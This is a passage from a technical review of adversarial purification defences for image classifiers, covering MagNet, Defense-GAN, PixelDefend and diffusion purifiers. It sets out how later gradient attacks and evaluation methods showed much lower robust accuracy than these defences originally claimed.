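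Even a factor of 6.3 is probably too high for a trained classifier. Training images differ mainly in the directions that a good projector keeps, so the classifier should rely on those directions more than on others. If those directions accounted for half of w's squared length, the factor would be only 1.4.

### MagNet and APE-GAN in 2017

Carlini and Wagner measured factors of about this size. They attacked MagNet in the grey-box setting that Meng and Chen designed it for. They trained 32 auto-encoders and searched for perturbations that got past all of them at once, both as detectors and as reformers. The defender used 16 different ones. They also attacked APE-GAN through its generator. Each attack aimed at a random wrong label. The table gives the mean L2 length of the perturbations.

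| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Length, no defence | Length, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.45 amounts to about 2/255 per pixel value. MagNet's random choice of auto-encoder kept accuracy at 92.6% when the attacker guessed the wrong one, but gave almost no protection against adversarial examples made to fool many auto-encoders at once.

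Carlini and Wagner also tested classifiers without a projector that were trained on images with added Gaussian noise. On MNIST, this increased the mean length of the adversarial perturbations nearly as much as MagNet did, by 30% (from 2.04 to 2.66) compared with 37%. On CIFAR-10, the increase was 18%, compared with 50% for MagNet.

APE-GAN moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. (These averages don't match the lengths in the table, and Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference.) It also made faint lines in the attacked images more pronounced. This shows that purification can amplify an attack, but the larger distance doesn't prove that APE-GAN projected badly, because even an ideal projection can leave an attacked image up to twice the perturbation's length from the original.

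### Gradients that are hidden, not harmless

MagNet and APE-GAN pass an image through a network once, so their gradients are easy to compute. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend run long searches, and their designers found them hard to attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker while leaving the adversarial examples in place. They describe three causes:

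- Some step of the defence has no derivative, or a numerically wrong one.
- Random choices at test time change the gradient from one run to the next.
- A long computation shrinks the gradient to almost nothing or inflates it.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness. Seven had obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

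Athalye and colleagues attacked the two search-based projectors with BPDA, which they introduced in the same paper. BPDA computes the gradient with the identity matrix in place of J, on the grounds that P(x) is close to x. Each step is inexact, but many such steps can still produce a successful attack.

The justification has a gap, because a projector can return nearly the same image and still have a J far from the identity. The linear projector above leaves every image in its subspace unchanged, but its J maps 764 of the 784 independent directions to zero.

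BPDA was still enough to break PixelDefend, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 46% to 9% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust. Adversarial training, one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST fell to 55% under perturbations of L2 length up to about 4. In the original white-box test, Samangouei and colleagues had sent gradients back through the whole search. That attack fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the perturbations. An attacker with no limit could replace a 4 with a 9, so an unlimited attack that usually fails must be faulty.

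Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, and several projectors' test results show them. Single-step FGSM did more damage than iterative PGD to A-VAE, the face purifier. Attacks from a substitute model did more damage to Defense-GAN than white-box attacks did. CMAP's accuracy rose when the perturbation limit doubled.

The overestimates continued after 2018. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine newer defences that adjust the image or the classifier during classification, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was too high in every case, by 5 to 52 percentage points. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier less robust. They also made classification take 2 to 518 times as long.

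The largest real gain came from a purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which repeatedly denoises the image with a score model. It raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, about half the published 69.7%. Another of the nine defences used PCA or small auto-encoders to project the classifier's internal activations instead of the image. Its accuracy fell from 34.5% to 5.6%, even though the perturbation limit was only 2/255.

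### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Attacks with better gradients can reveal weaknesses in an imperfect projector, but they don't show whether a perfect one would work. Athalye and colleagues tested this on MNIST by searching a GAN's latent codes for a generated image G(z) that was close to a given test image but misclassified. A perfect projection onto the generator's surface would leave G(z) unchanged, so the classifier would still mislabel it. The researchers found such an image for every test image they tried, at a mean distance of about 2.1, which is 1.46 times the distance needed to fool the undefended classifier.

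These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. As with Invert-and-Classify, the search ended at slightly different codes, which often restored the right label. Defense-GAN therefore withstood this attack better than a perfect projector would have.

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues removed this accidental protection. They also searched the latent codes, but looked for images that the classifier would still mislabel after small random changes, which stood in for the projector's error. This cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% under the same perturbation limit that Athalye and colleagues used. Samangouei and colleagues had recommended a shorter search, whose results vary more from run to run, and with that search accuracy was 5%.

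A defender could object that a GAN's surface also contains unnatural images, such as blends of a 4 and a 9, so an example on that surface need not lie on the true data manifold. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* by building a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN for detailed images, on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, then replaced every photograph with the closest image they could find on the generator's surface. The resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images.

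Classifiers trained in several ways were each attacked both off and on the manifold. The off-manifold attack changed pixels by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attack changed each number in the latent code by up to 0.02.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, latent codes (one step) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
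| Adversarial, latent codes (five steps) | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial, both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

The ordinary classifier mislabelled almost every image under the latent-code attack. A projector couldn't have helped, because those images were already on the manifold. Training against one attack gave little or no robustness to the other. Accuracy under the latent-code attack was 7.2% after training on pixel perturbations, and accuracy under the pixel attack was at most 0.3% after training on latent codes.

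The last two columns don't show which attack is harder to resist, because the limit on latent codes doesn't directly limit the change in pixels. In Lin and colleagues' examples, on-manifold attacks had to change the meaningful parts of the image more strongly to fool the more robust classifiers. A large enough change of this kind might lead a person to label the image differently too.

Training on latent codes raised clean accuracy by up to six points. This may be because on-manifold adversarial examples are natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong in the ordinary way, so training on them works like adding data. If so, projection can raise robust accuracy no higher than the classifier's accuracy on the hardest natural images near each input.

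The experiment also narrows Meng and Chen's claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold "with high probability". That may be true of attacks that ignore the manifold, but an attacker can choose to stay on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes work that uses generative models to create whole adversarial images, without starting from a real image or limiting the distance from one.

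### Training on both kinds

The last row of the table shows dual manifold adversarial training, which Lin and colleagues proposed. It adds the loss on the worst pixel perturbation to the loss on the worst change of latent code. Compared with training on pixel perturbations alone, it lowered accuracy by one point under the pixel attack and raised it by 13 points under the latent-code attack. It improved accuracy by about ten points against two attacks not used in training, one limited in L2 and one that adds artificial fog.

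Here the generator only supplies training examples. At test time, images go straight to the classifier, so the attacker has no projector to exploit and classification takes no longer than usual.

Ilyas and colleagues made a similar change. They alternated ordinary adversarial training with training on pairs of generated images that were close together but that the classifier labelled differently. For MNIST, they report these accuracies under white-box PGD with 40 steps:

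| Training | L2 limit 1.5 | L2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial training plus generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The bottom row is impressive but a little suspicious, because raising the limit by two thirds lowered this classifier's score by one point, while the others lost 14 and 22. An attack that hardly improves with a larger limit may be stuck. Running PGD for 100 steps gave nearly the same results, but a different kind of attack would be a better check. The method also needs a good generator and careful tuning. With too many generated pairs, the classifier could learn features peculiar to the generator and do no better than chance on real digits.

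### Keeping the defence secret

A defence can't rely only on keeping the projector's parameters secret, because an attacker can train copies of the projector, as MagNet's grey-box failure shows. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defender should assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries.

Hiding the whole defence helps more, but only while it stays secret. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests this on AI agents that shop on web pages, using two simple transformations instead of projectors. When the attacker didn't know the transformation, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew it, accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with Gaussian noise. The samples were small, and the interval around the 8.3% figure runs from 1.7% to 16.7%.

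### Randomness and the re-evaluation of DiffPure

A defence can also make random choices that even a white-box attacker can't predict. Diffusion purifiers do this whenever they add noise. The standard response is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random runs. It finds perturbations that work for most random choices, but needs more computation.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests how much protection the randomness provides by also giving the attacker the random choices. It concludes that diffusion purifiers are robust mainly because they are unpredictable, and that they have little ability to remove perturbations. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it learns to remove them.

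*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) suggests that the robustness of diffusion purification comes partly from what the model has learned about images, not only from randomness. The paper compares diffusion models that all add random noise but were trained on different data, using each to purify CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 itself gave 35.5% robust accuracy, and one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, gave 37.9%. A model trained on a dataset called FOOD gave only 7.7%, although its clean accuracy was still 82.8%.

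Much of DiffPure's reported robustness came from inexact gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a version of the denoising process with fewer, longer steps. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. Its accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, which is usually used to evaluate static classifiers, so they recommend PGD with EOT for random purifiers.

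They also tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that pulls each denoising step towards the input image. They compared two similarity measures for this pull, squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure.

| Guidance towards the input | Clean | BPDA | PGD through the shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

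Guidance improves clean accuracy but removes much of the robustness. This loss is not visible under BPDA, where the three settings are within two points of one another. Someone who relied on BPDA might therefore choose SSIM for its clean accuracy, although it is by far the least robust of the three.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's failure against diffusion purifiers to its assumption that the output P(x) is close to the input x. JPEG compression and blurring leave a clean image nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter it substantially. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image. More often, it smooths or redirects the perturbation.

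Du and colleagues use exact gradients to show how much BPDA can overstate a purifier's robustness. To save memory, they recompute each purification step when its gradient is needed instead of storing every step. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy under BPDA but 41.8% under attack with exact gradients. For a purifier that takes 1,500 small, noisy steps guided by an energy-based model, accuracy fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1% with exact gradients. The white-box results that Hoang and colleagues report for PurSAMERE also need to be checked with exact gradients, because they rely on BPDA.

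Even with exact gradients, an evaluator still has to decide how to score a random defence. Suppose an adversarial example fools the classifier after 20% of purifications. A single trial will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection to single-trial tests. A defender can respond by purifying the image ten times and taking a vote. In this example, more than half the votes would be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

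*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured both cases with corrected gradients. The table lists its results for DiffPure alongside the others, for CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | approximate | one purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | shortened process | one purification | 46.8% |
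| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | exact | majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | exact | all ten correct | 17.2% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | average of 50 | 42.8% |

The later results agree well after accounting for differences in scoring, although the classifiers and test images differ somewhat. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8%, also with exact gradients. DiffPure seems to keep about 40% to 47% accuracy if the attacker gets one try or the defender takes a vote, and less than 20% if the attacker can keep trying.

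Kassis and colleagues also prove that a gradient attack on the whole system acts on the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and can steer the denoising towards outputs that the classifier mislabels. They present this as a refutation of the idea that diffusion purifiers project onto the data manifold. The theorem doesn't establish that, because any differentiable projector passes gradients in the same way, and the theorem doesn't bound how far a perturbation of a given size can move the output. The measured accuracies are stronger evidence than the theorem.

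MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The original tests left out these derivatives and reported 92.7% robust accuracy. When they were included, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote and 2.7% when every purification had to be classified correctly.

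Thorough testing still takes a lot of computing time. Du and colleagues say that a 100-step attack can take several days. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports using two A100 GPUs for two days to attack a diffusion purifier, whose estimated worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%. Athalye and colleagues still reject slowness as a form of protection, because making adversarial examples slower to find doesn't make a defence more robust.

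### Purification beside adversarial training

Adversarial training is the natural baseline because its gradients are easy to compute and its results have held up better. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers adversarially trained classifiers with robust accuracies of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 26% to 64% on ImageNet at 4/255.

On three smaller datasets, the strongest version of AMRM-Pure comes close to adversarial training. The results in the table come from *AMRM-Pure*. The adversarially trained classifiers are those that Lee and Kim list for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and those that *AMRM-Pure* lists for CIFAR-100. All perturbations are limited to 8/255.

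| Dataset | AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| SVHN | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The purifier's figures come from PGD with EOT and the others from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, purification lowers clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, with 93.1% for AMRM-Pure and 87.5% for the adversarially trained classifier. But the fine-tuning was a form of adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

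In 2023, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. DiffPure reached 38.7%, and their own version, which purifies each image eight times with gradually increasing noise, reached 42.2%. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison reached 39.1%. In 2026, Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure using exact gradients and reduced its robust accuracy to 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a larger classifier. They did not test Lee and Kim's version.

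Purification compares most favourably with adversarial training under L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, Lee and Kim's purifier kept at least 83.6% accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size fell to 78.8% under AutoAttack.

Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. When Lee and Kim did this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. The classifier had learned to handle perturbed images rather than purified ones, and the purifier may also have given the attacker another component to exploit.

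Diffusion purification and adversarial training both fail against smooth perturbations that spread over many neighbouring pixels. Kassis and colleagues limited these perturbations by the perceptual measure LPIPS instead of by the change to each pixel. Diffusion noise masks them poorly, partly because they can be larger than the usual limits allow. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 0.8%. Wesego and Rooshenas found 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, but report that a version of TARO with an added model of adversarial perturbations remained substantially more robust.
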